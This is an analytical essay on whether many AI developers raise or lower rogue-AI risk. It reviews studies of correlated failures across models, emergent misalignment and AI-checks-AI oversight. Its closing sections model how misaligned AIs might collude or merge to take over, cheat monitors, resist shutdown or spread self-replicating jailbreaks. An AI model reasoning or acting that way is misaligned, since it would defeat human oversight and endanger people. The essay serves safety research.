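The risk from rogue AI probably lies between two extremes, one where a single misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe and one where every model must be misaligned. Let *s* be the chance of a catastrophe when some models are misaligned but at least one is aligned. The value of *s* depends largely on whether defenders can stay ahead of attackers who have similar models. If a catastrophe is certain when every model is misaligned, the overall chance of catastrophe is the chance that all models are misaligned, plus *s* times the chance that only some are.

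| Chance of catastrophe if only some models fail (*s*) | One company | Five, independent | Five, a fifth of failures shared | Five, all failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (all must fail) | 10% | 0.001% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 10% |
| 100% (one is enough) | 10% | 41% | 36% | 10% |

Five companies are safer than one if *s* is below about 24%, and more dangerous if it is above that. The threshold hardly changes when a fifth of the failures are shared, because the shared cause would be just as catastrophic with one company as with five. But the number of companies matters less as more failures are shared, and if most are, the shared cause is a bigger concern than diffusion.

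The threshold also falls as the number of companies grows. With independent failures, it is 50% for two companies, about 15% for ten and about 10% for fifty. With fifty companies, at least one model is almost certain to be misaligned, so defenders would have to prevent catastrophe about 90% of the time just to match the risk from one company. Even this understates the risk from diffusion, because on average five of the fifty models would be misaligned at once, and five are presumably harder to contain than one.

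These figures hold *p* fixed, which is probably not quite right. Bostrom's argument about close races implies that each of five competitors might be less careful than a company with no rivals. If hurrying raised *p* from 10% to 15%, the chance that at least one of the five fails would be 56%, assuming independent failures. Outside scrutiny could lower *p*.

### Where a shared cause could come from

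Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, a common feature that exposes several parts to it. Typical coupling factors are shared design, software, staff or procedures. Engineers can remove the root cause, or they can separate the parts so that it no longer reaches all of them.

For AI companies, the most obvious coupling factor is the way they train models to behave. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. One of the three is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they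 rate highly. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai asked whether several techniques could protect one system, and their analysis rests on judgement rather than measurement. But it applies fairly directly to several companies. If they all rely on the same few techniques, a condition that defeats those techniques at one company is likely to defeat them at the others. Two companies with very different methods might therefore provide more protection than ten with the same method.

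Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards will fail together only once in ten billion tries. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others.

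That advice makes sense if any one sound system can contain the rest. If one rogue system is enough for a catastrophe, every company should instead copy the safest known method, because an unusual method with a higher failure rate adds another way for something to go wrong. Using the same method would help even if all methods had the same failure rate. If five systems each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 41% when failures are independent and 10% when they always coincide. People who disagree about diffusion therefore have reason to disagree about whether companies should standardise their safety methods.

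Separately built systems can fail together even without a common method. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) cites classic studies in which different programs written to do the same job often made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. It also points out that different AI models can fail together because they all read the same corrupted evidence, even when the fault is not in their weights. If five companies' models investigated a break-in using one log that the attacker had altered, all five could reach the same wrong conclusion without any of them malfunctioning.

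### More operators or more lineages

A model lineage is a model and every copy or fine-tuned version of it. Publishing a model's weights can greatly increase the number of operators but adds at most one lineage that people outside the developer can use.

Each operator adds its own risk. Suppose a thousand organisations run a published model, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing control of it through its own carelessness or bad luck. By the formula for at least one failure, the chance that somebody loses control is 63%. To bring that down to 1%, each operator would have to cut its own risk to about 0.001%. With only ten operators, the chance would be 1% even if each kept its 0.1% risk.

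The other 999 operators offer some protection against this kind of accident, because they can respond using their own copies, which are still sound. But every copy shares any fault in the weights, so such a fault is equally likely whether one organisation runs the model or a thousand do. In this simple picture, adding operators mostly raises the chance that something goes wrong somewhere, and it takes more lineages to lower the chance that everything goes wrong at once.

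The number of operators still matters to defence, because a sound model helps only people who can run it. GLM-5.2 would have come from a separate lineage from the attacker's models even if Z.AI had kept it closed, but Hugging Face could count on using it only because the weights were public.

Accidents at different operators can also share a cause. If most operators install the same agent software with the same unsafe default settings, their accidents will come in clusters. The chance of at least one accident would then be lower than 63%, but an accident would more often involve hundreds of operators at once.

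Lineages are also hard to count. A heavily fine-tuned model may behave differently from its parent but keep some of the parent's faults. A model distilled from a rival's answers has its own weights but may not be fully independent of the rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity, because models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

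### Hubinger's case that advanced AIs will be alike

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the first advanced AI systems would probably either all be aligned or all be misaligned. He reasoned that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to rent or buy it than to train their own. A few, such as governments that don't trust a foreign supplier, will build a competitor, but they will copy whatever worked the first time because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each system to help build the next, so the first system's alignment or misalignment will tend to carry over. In his view, less careful developers will arrive eventually, but by then their systems will be too far behind to be very dangerous.

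If that is right, people with aligned AIs will rarely face a misaligned AI of similar strength, because the two kinds won't exist at the same time. Hubinger concluded that the alignment of the first advanced system matters enormously. This conclusion equally weakens the hope that good AIs will stop bad ones and the fear of one bad system among many good ones.

Six years later, the prediction about cost looks only partly right. More than half a dozen companies in the United States, China and France train their own large models, so there are more lineages than you would expect from Hubinger's argument. The prediction that competitors would copy one another's methods looks more accurate, judging by their wide use of the same alignment techniques.

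The main objection at the time was that similar algorithms need not produce similar alignment. One commenter expected alignment to depend a good deal on fine-tuning, which varies with the system's job. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly points it towards a task and doesn't change its ultimate goal. Another commenter suggested that a competitor in a hurry might copy what makes a system capable but skip what makes it safe. Hubinger thought that anyone building an AI would want it aligned, and that copying the existing method would be the easiest way to align it. That reply works for a cautious competitor but is much less convincing for published weights, because anyone who downloads a sound model can deliberately train out its safeguards, producing a misbehaving system in the same lineage as the sound ones.

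Another objection is that when training fails to give a system the intended goal, the goal it gets instead may be more or less random, so two failures would probably produce different goals. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that a training process favours certain simple substitutes for the intended goal, which might look random to people but come out much the same each time. The agent that learned to go to a fixed spot instead of to a coin is a small example, and other agents trained in the same way could easily learn the same substitute. No one knows whether very capable systems would converge like this.

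Five models could therefore all be misaligned for the same reason and still have conflicting goals. One commenter compared AI systems to the fighter planes of the Second World War, which were very similar in design whichever country built them. The comparison was meant to support Hubinger, but those similar planes also fought each other. The arithmetic above would count the five misaligned models as a total failure, since no aligned system is left to help people. The models might still check one another, depending on whether they would fight or cooperate.

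### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat all models as equally strong. If one company's system could defeat the other four together, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether that system was aligned, since it could restrain the others and they could not stop it. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 10%, however many weaker systems there were. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lead of weeks could be enough to put a system in that position.

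The formulas also leave out when failures happen. A shared flaw is most dangerous when it affects every model at about the same time. If it shows up in one model a year before the others, people may be able to repair the rest.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ a "naive model" of the risk from many AI systems, partly because it ignores how people react to failed attempts. They consider a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempting something catastrophic. The total risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being caught, the total risk is 10%, because the first attempt either succeeds or leads the developer to withdraw every system. If nobody reacted, the chance of at least one success in five such attempts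 would be 41%.

A developer with a closed model can respond in roughly this way. Five rival developers could do the same if they agreed to stop together. If the weights were published, some operators would stop after a warning and defenders would improve their protections, but nobody could withdraw every copy. The naive formula is therefore closer to the truth for open-weight models than for closed ones.

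The formulas also leave out the ways systems affect one another. Misaligned systems that acted together could leave people no time to react to the first attempt. One failure can also cause the next. Engineers call this a cascade and usually distinguish it from a common-cause failure. Clymer and colleagues describe a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) that also tells the model to pass the prompt on to other AI systems. It could spread through a population of systems like a computer virus. Training the models separately would slow it down only if the same prompt didn't work on all of them.

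## How alike the failures of different models are

Nobody knows what share of misalignment has a common cause, because there are too few confirmed cases. Ordinary mistakes are much easier to count, and researchers have spent decades checking whether separately made systems make the same ones, first with human-written programs and more recently with AI models.

### Separately written programs

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed guarding against bugs by having several teams write their own versions of the same program. A computer would run every version and use the answer that most of them gave. If the versions fail independently, most of them will hardly ever be wrong on the same input. Airbus used a similar method on its A310 airliner, where two separately written programs controlled the flaps and shut the system down if they disagreed.

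*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption statistically. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference version's.

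The programs were very good individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The common faults turned up at both universities, so the students' location didn't explain the overlap. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees.

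Critics blamed the students and the way they had worked. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also reported that programs with quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, could fail on the same input.

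*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. The table compares the two experiments, and its bottom row is calculated from the published failure counts.

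| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting removed about 94% of the failures in the students' programs and 66% of those in the agents', so it is well worth doing to reduce bugs. But the number of failures left was about 40 times what would be expected if failures were independent for the students' programs, and over 400 times for the agents'. Anyone who had assumed independence and concluded that a disaster was practically impossible would have been badly wrong.

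The agents' remaining failures came almost entirely from one mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' models. Adding a correct third program to two that share the mistake doesn't help, because the two outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 68% never failed, and nearly all the others failed on about 419 inputs.

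*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, so its results don't rest on a single specification that might be unusual. When the programs came from different models, voting among three gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five gave 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different models therefore helped considerably, while using more programs or rewording the request made little difference.

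They also found that combining different models can make results worse. The most reliable pair, voting together, did slightly worse than the better of the two did alone. Programs that seemed to fail differently often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of them used only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

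These voting figures may understate how much different models would help against a rogue AI. A vote among three fails when two are wrong, but a single sound system might be enough to stop a rogue one if the sound system were strong enough. At least one system would still have to be free of the shared fault, and in the 2026 repetition the fault appeared across languages and companies.

### Wrong answers in common

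Multiple-choice tests allow much larger comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give a third. In another collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

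Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random choice overstates how alike the models are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If a question is designed to catch people who forget a minus sign, two models that forget it will choose the same wrong answer even if they have nothing else in common. But whatever the reason for a shared mistake, the second model won't catch it for someone using it to check the first.

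Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure designed to correct for accuracy. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

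κ = (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*),

where *observed* is how often the two models agree and *expected* is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and each question has three wrong options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so *expected* is about 65%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so that a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice.)

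Similarity between models matters when one AI checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. If a company used a similar model to inspect a suspect one, the inspector might accept the mistakes it was meant to catch.

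If errors become more alike as models improve, diversity will give less protection just when people need it most. But in programming, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, partly because they avoided elementary mistakes that several weaker models shared. The researchers didn't test the largest models, and code differs from multiple choice, so the two results may not conflict. Part of the multiple-choice trend could also come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, the most accurate models will agree on the true answer and the test will mark them all wrong. The trend is a good reason for concern, but it's too early to assume it will continue in much more capable systems.

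Forecasting questions are another way to test whether models make similar errors. Nobody knew the answers when the questions were written, but they had been settled by the time Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 of them. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

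That conclusion is much too strong, because of how Spiro defines an error. It is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without reading the question. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. The three models were far more accurate than that, so the comparison isn't exact, but a figure like 0.77 doesn't show by itself that they reason alike. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

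*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, the most careful of these studies, examined what kind of difference between models predicts that they will fail separately. The researchers collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file-compression program. Such programs save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the models probably write in similar ways. The researchers then checked whether pairs that wrote less alike were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

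Pairs of models that differed more were less likely to fail together, though the effect was modest. After adjusting for ability and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between difference and shared failure was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and it was negative on all ten tests. Differences in what the answers meant predicted almost nothing on their own after adjusting for ability. Agreement on wrong answers beyond the expected level was about half as great among the most different pairs as among the most similar. A defender choosing a second model could therefore do better by measuring how it differs from the first than by checking that another company made it.

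The expected level in that study comes from how the other 36 models answered each question. This is a sensible way to find out what makes particular pairs alike, but it counts a mistake that nearly every model makes as expected. Those mistakes matter most to anyone worried about all models failing at once.

### From mistakes to misalignment

A model that gets a geometry problem wrong isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The experiments closest to misalignment itself are on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

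Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether this happens to different models in the same way. They fine-tuned models from three families, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, on thousands of examples of bad advice, and all the models became misaligned. Several companies that unknowingly trained on the same contaminated data could therefore end up with misaligned models at the same time, even if they had built them separately.

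All three model families were vulnerable to the same data, but the examples that did the most damage differed from model to model. In one OLMo model trained on bad career advice, about 45% of test answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the training examples reduced this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Influence rankings computed on one family helped somewhat in choosing which examples to remove for a model from another family, but less than rankings computed on the model itself.

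Some earlier research suggested that emergent misalignment also looks much the same inside a model whatever data caused it. Researchers can take the average difference between a model's internal activity when it gives harmful answers and when it gives harmless ones, which gives them a direction they can suppress. In that earlier research, the directions from models trained on different bad datasets were nearly parallel. If that were true in general, one detector might recognise many kinds of misaligned model, and one remedy might work on them all.

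*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of bad training data do not always shift a model in the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored about zero. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. The data's format also mattered, since rewriting the same bad advice as computer code made it much less harmful to train on.

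Li and colleagues trained the same base model on different data and found that "misaligned" can describe quite different internal changes, even in models that started out identical. This weakens the idea that all misaligned systems would converge on one kind of misalignment, and it makes a single detector for all of them harder for a defender to build. Because the study used only one base model, it doesn't show how two companies' models would differ.

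In all these experiments, researchers misaligned the models on purpose and then measured how harmful their answers were. A model that recommends something dangerous in a conversation may have no goal that it would pursue for days, so the experiments are better evidence about how different models come to behave badly than about what a rogue system would try to achieve.

### Where the likeness comes from

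Shared training data is the most obvious cause of similar failures. Every large developer trains on much of the public internet, including what people have written there about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether that writing affects how a model behaves. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, changing only the material about AI, and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to the current model's values.

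With ordinary web text, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, the figure fell to 31%. When they instead kept the web text unfiltered and added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, it fell to 9%. Most of that advantage remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The 45% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model choosing at random would score 50%. Extra stories about misbehaving AI had inconsistent effects. They raised the score to 51% at first, but after the later training that model did better than the one with ordinary web text. Still, the experiment shows that a source every developer uses can shift a model's choices about oversight and power, and that a developer can counter this by adding documents of its own. If one company did so and its rivals didn't,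 their models would have one less cause of failure in common.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis that found security vulnerabilities in at least 62% of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. The models made broadly the same errors, which Ghanem attributes to the insecure human code they learned from. An AI that learned from the same code may also miss those errors when it checks a program.

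Distillation could make models alike more directly, because a distilled model learns to reproduce its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and may also learn to refuse similar requests. If several open-weight developers trained on answers from the same two or three closed models, their models could share faults with one another and with those closed models. Ghanem lists a common teacher as one possible cause of similar errors in two models, but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

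Outsiders often can't tell whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Such a close match suggests a common origin, but the answers alone can't show whether it was distillation, shared weights or something else.

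Distillation helps open models catch up, which gives defenders who rely on them stronger models to work with. But a defender who uses a distilled model against the model it learned from has less reason to expect the two to fail separately. Ideally, defenders would find out before an emergency which models their own had learned from.

Distillation may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's preferences even when the outputs are unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. This happens mainly when both models have the same base model, the version that exists before training for a particular use, so it is more of a danger among versions of one open-weight model than between rival companies' models. A rival's model could still learn bad habits that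 are visible in the answers it is trained on.

Developers also use similar training methods. Spiro suggests that human feedback may have pushed models from different companies towards the same ways of judging probabilities, but didn't test this. This is plausible because raters at different companies probably reward many of the same things, such as a confident tone. Shared safety tests could have a similar effect. If every company adjusts its models until they pass the same tests, the models may all remain weak in whatever those tests don't cover.

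The strongest measured similarity is among models built on the same base. In the larger of the two collections that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the base also partly determines which questions bring out misalignment. They compared Qwen models that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned with the original base model, question by question. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the base model tended to draw more from the misaligned models too, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

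The fine-tuning itself could still matter a lot. But if a hundred companies build products on one open-weight model, the products may well fail on some of the same questions, even if each company fine-tunes the model on different data.

### What keeps models apart

The same studies suggest some ways for defenders to reduce this similarity. One is to choose models carefully, because some pairs fail in much less similar ways than others. In the programming experiment, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair. Groups of three programs drawn from those two models achieved 59% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 69%, compared with 43% and 44% for all groups. Choosing the right pair therefore made much more difference than adding programs.

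Ghanem proposes a way to test whether a checker is independent of the system it checks. Researchers measure how often the checker misses flaws they planted and how often it misses flaws the system produced. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the system's own, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less useful against that system than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two fail independently.

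Some checks, such as a mathematical proof that a program never writes outside its own memory, don't involve a trained model and so don't depend on what any AI learned from the internet. Ghanem argues that proofs and conventional code-analysis tools can restore independent checking for the kinds of fault they cover. They can't establish whether the specification is right, and nobody has yet proved that a large model has good intentions. But these methods could limit what a misaligned model can do to a computer system, and they would keep working even if every available AI had the same flaw.

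Developers could also make their models differ on purpose, by using different data about AI, different alignment methods or different tests. But each company bears the burden of being different while the benefit goes mostly to everyone else, so competition alone probably won't produce much variety.

### Why shared mistakes don't establish shared goals

The studies of quiz errors can't measure how often models would become misaligned together. Two models could give the same wrong answers in chemistry because they were trained on the same bad textbook, yet have quite different goals. Two others could be good at different subjects, and so make different errors on a quiz, even though training had taught both to resist being switched off. A model with a bad goal may also be able to give the right answer but withhold it.

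They are more useful for judging whether other models could help once something has gone wrong. A defending model has to read logs, find weaknesses and notice deception, and ordinary mistakes matter in all of these tasks. If it has the same blind spots as the rogue system, it may overlook an attack even though its own goals are sound. But the rogue system might also fail to notice some of the defender's moves because of those blind spots.

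Measuring shared failure directly becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable. Two systems that each fail once in a million trials would fail together once in a trillion if their failures were independent. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, testers would need about a billion trials to see it happen once.

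A misaligned AI model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, a difficulty that missile software didn't have. Anyone who relies on several models to contain a rogue one therefore has to use judgement to choose β, the shared fraction of failures in the earlier calculations. The students' and agents' programs give no reason to set β to zero.

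## Whether misaligned systems would oppose one another or side together

Several misaligned systems could have quite different goals, even if the same training flaw made them all misaligned. If they fought or reported one another, people might get through a period in which no powerful AI was aligned. If they cooperated, several misaligned systems would be more dangerous than one.

### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

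Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 and again in 2022 that AI safety researchers had too quickly dismissed the promising idea of having superintelligent systems check one another. Many of them assumed that such systems would inevitably act as one. Drexler considers systems that answer questions at a superhuman level, any of which might lie in pursuit of its own goals. Without trusting any of them, people would have several systems propose answers and others look for faults. A lie would then get through only if every critic that noticed it kept quiet.

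He lists conditions that make this silence hard to arrange. Wide diffusion would help with some of them and hurt others.

| Condition that hinders collusion | Likely effect of diffusion |
|---|---|
| Many systems, all of which must take part | More systems, though a plot may need only a few of them |
| Different training, knowledge and roles | More variety with several developers, little if everyone runs one published model |
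| Few channels of communication | Worse, because agents can meet anywhere on the internet |
| One-off decisions that other systems can't observe | Worse, because agents keep records and deal with each other repeatedly |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Probably worse, because models learn from much of the same public text |

Drexler has in mind a designer who decides which systems exist and what each one can see. Nobody has that control over AI agents in the wider world. Anthropic expects in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. Drexler's argument is therefore a stronger case for a careful developer using many models to check each other than for publishing weights.

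Drexler also claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. One critic pointed out that copies of the same model might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler replied that designers should count copies as a single source of information, and could still limit communication between them. A designer can do that, but when thousands of operators make their own arrangements, the number that fail to prevent collusion matters a good deal.

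Some people expect misaligned AIs to fight even if nobody arranges it. An AI whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips is threatened as much by an AI whose goal is staples as by people. It is also threatened by its own developer's next model, which may have slightly different goals. Waiting lets it grow stronger but also lets rivals appear. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1% now and doubles every year, and that all the misaligned AIs would be equally likely to win a fight among themselves afterward. If their number grows from one by 50% a year, waiting five years raises its overall chance from 1% to about 4%. If their number triples every year, its overall chance falls the longer it waits, so its best move is to attack at once.

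In the second case, people would see a series of hopeless attacks, which would give them plenty of warning. Rival AIs would also have a reason to help people stop whichever system was closest to winning. But this assumes that only one AI can get what it wants. If two of them could agree to divide the winnings, a new rival would also be a possible partner.

### The case that they would ally against people

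Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, replied to Drexler. He thinks it is hubris to expect human arrangements to make twenty systems far cleverer than people betray one another when they would all do better by cooperating. The systems may find a way around those arrangements that no person thought of.

Yudkowsky argues that misaligned systems could have reason to cooperate even if they shared no goals. Suppose one wants paperclips, another wants staples, and people are about to switch both off. Each would prefer a coin toss for control of the world to being switched off, because an even chance of control is better than none. They would have no reason to cooperate only if their goals were exact opposites, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

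Some readers objected that two systems that each want all the world's resources are enemies in the long run, and that either could just as well ally with people. The point about the long run is fair, but an alliance against people has to last only until people lose. An AI does have a choice of allies, though, and it would depend on who could offer the AI the most and whose promises it could trust.

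Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a reason to think AIs would trust each other's promises more. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other side is hiding. A merger avoids some of those costs but makes it harder to keep everyone in the combined firm working towards its goals. AIs might be able to merge more cheaply, by building a third AI to pursue both their aims. If *A* and *B* are numerical scores that the two AIs give to possible outcomes, the new AI could be built to maximise

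*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*,

where the weight *w* reflects how much each side brings to the deal. Both could watch the construction and hand over their resources bit by bit.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that such laws would also protect people's property. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so the safest systems might be excluded from the most powerful coalitions. That would make it harder for good AIs to outcompete bad ones.

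No current AI can merge with another in this way. The weights of a large model are hard for anyone to interpret, and a system that could prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. AIs would probably get better at making binding deals gradually, so they could be very useful for some time before they could rely on one another.

Published weights might shorten that period. An AI that wanted to conspire with an open-weight model could first test its offer on a downloaded copy. People could run the same test to find out which models would report a plot. The results would be less reliable if the operator had fine-tuned the deployed model, which an outsider often couldn't know.

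Misaligned AIs might ally even if they can't merge or read each other's minds, because they could negotiate with each other more easily than with people. Rival European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of Africa and Asia between them. They hated each other more than they hated the people they colonised, but they also understood each other better and negotiated far more often. A local ruler who offered to help one power against another might find that the two had already discussed the offer and agreed on something better for themselves. AIs that talk to each other thousands of times faster than people can follow would have a similar advantage.

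The history is less one-sided than that. The Iroquois played Britain and France off against each other for about half a century, until Britain drove France out of the region. Humans also start from a much stronger position than most colonised nations did, since they own the computers and decide which AIs run on them. The analogy works better as a warning about what happens after humans lose that position.

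Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares people managing AIs to a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest. A companion page, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, adds that people couldn't join the AIs' deals even if invited, because they couldn't tell from a jointly built AI's design whether it would cheat them.

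Drexler responds to this kind of argument by proposing to use AIs before they are that strong. Limited systems would design defences and test them against simulated attacks, so that stronger systems' plans would have little effect. Yudkowsky doubts that weak systems could achieve enough before stronger ones arrived, perhaps six months later. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve and how good defences can get.

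### When informing on a plot would pay

A simple example makes it easier to see what each side is relying on. Two misaligned AIs consider a joint takeover. It would succeed with probability *s* and give each of them half of everything it wants. If it failed, they would get nothing. An AI that informs on the plot instead receives a sure reward *r*, measured as a share of all it wants. Informing pays when

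*r* > *s*/2.

Suppose *r* is 5%. If the takeover's chance of success, *s*, is 5%, plotting is worth 2.5%, so the AI does better by informing. If *s* is 20%, plotting is worth 10%, so the AI does better by keeping quiet. The two options are equally good when *s* is 10%.

If each AI thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will inform, the value of plotting falls to (1 − *q*)*s*/2. With *s* at 20% and *r* at 5%, informing is the better choice once *q* is above 50%. The same two AIs could therefore stay loyal to each other if they trusted each other, or rush to inform if they didn't. Dai's mergers and inspections would lower *q*, while Drexler's limits on communication would raise it.

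Adding plotters also shrinks each one's share. Ten equal partners would each get a tenth, so with the same 5% reward for reporting the plot, a takeover would need more than a 50% chance of success to keep them loyal. Recruiting is also risky because plotters may not know which systems are aligned, and an aligned AI would report them without any reward. If each system they approach has an independent 10% chance of reporting them, the plot stays secret 81% of the time after two approaches but only 35% of the time after ten. If all ten are copies of one model, approaching them all may be little riskier than approaching one.

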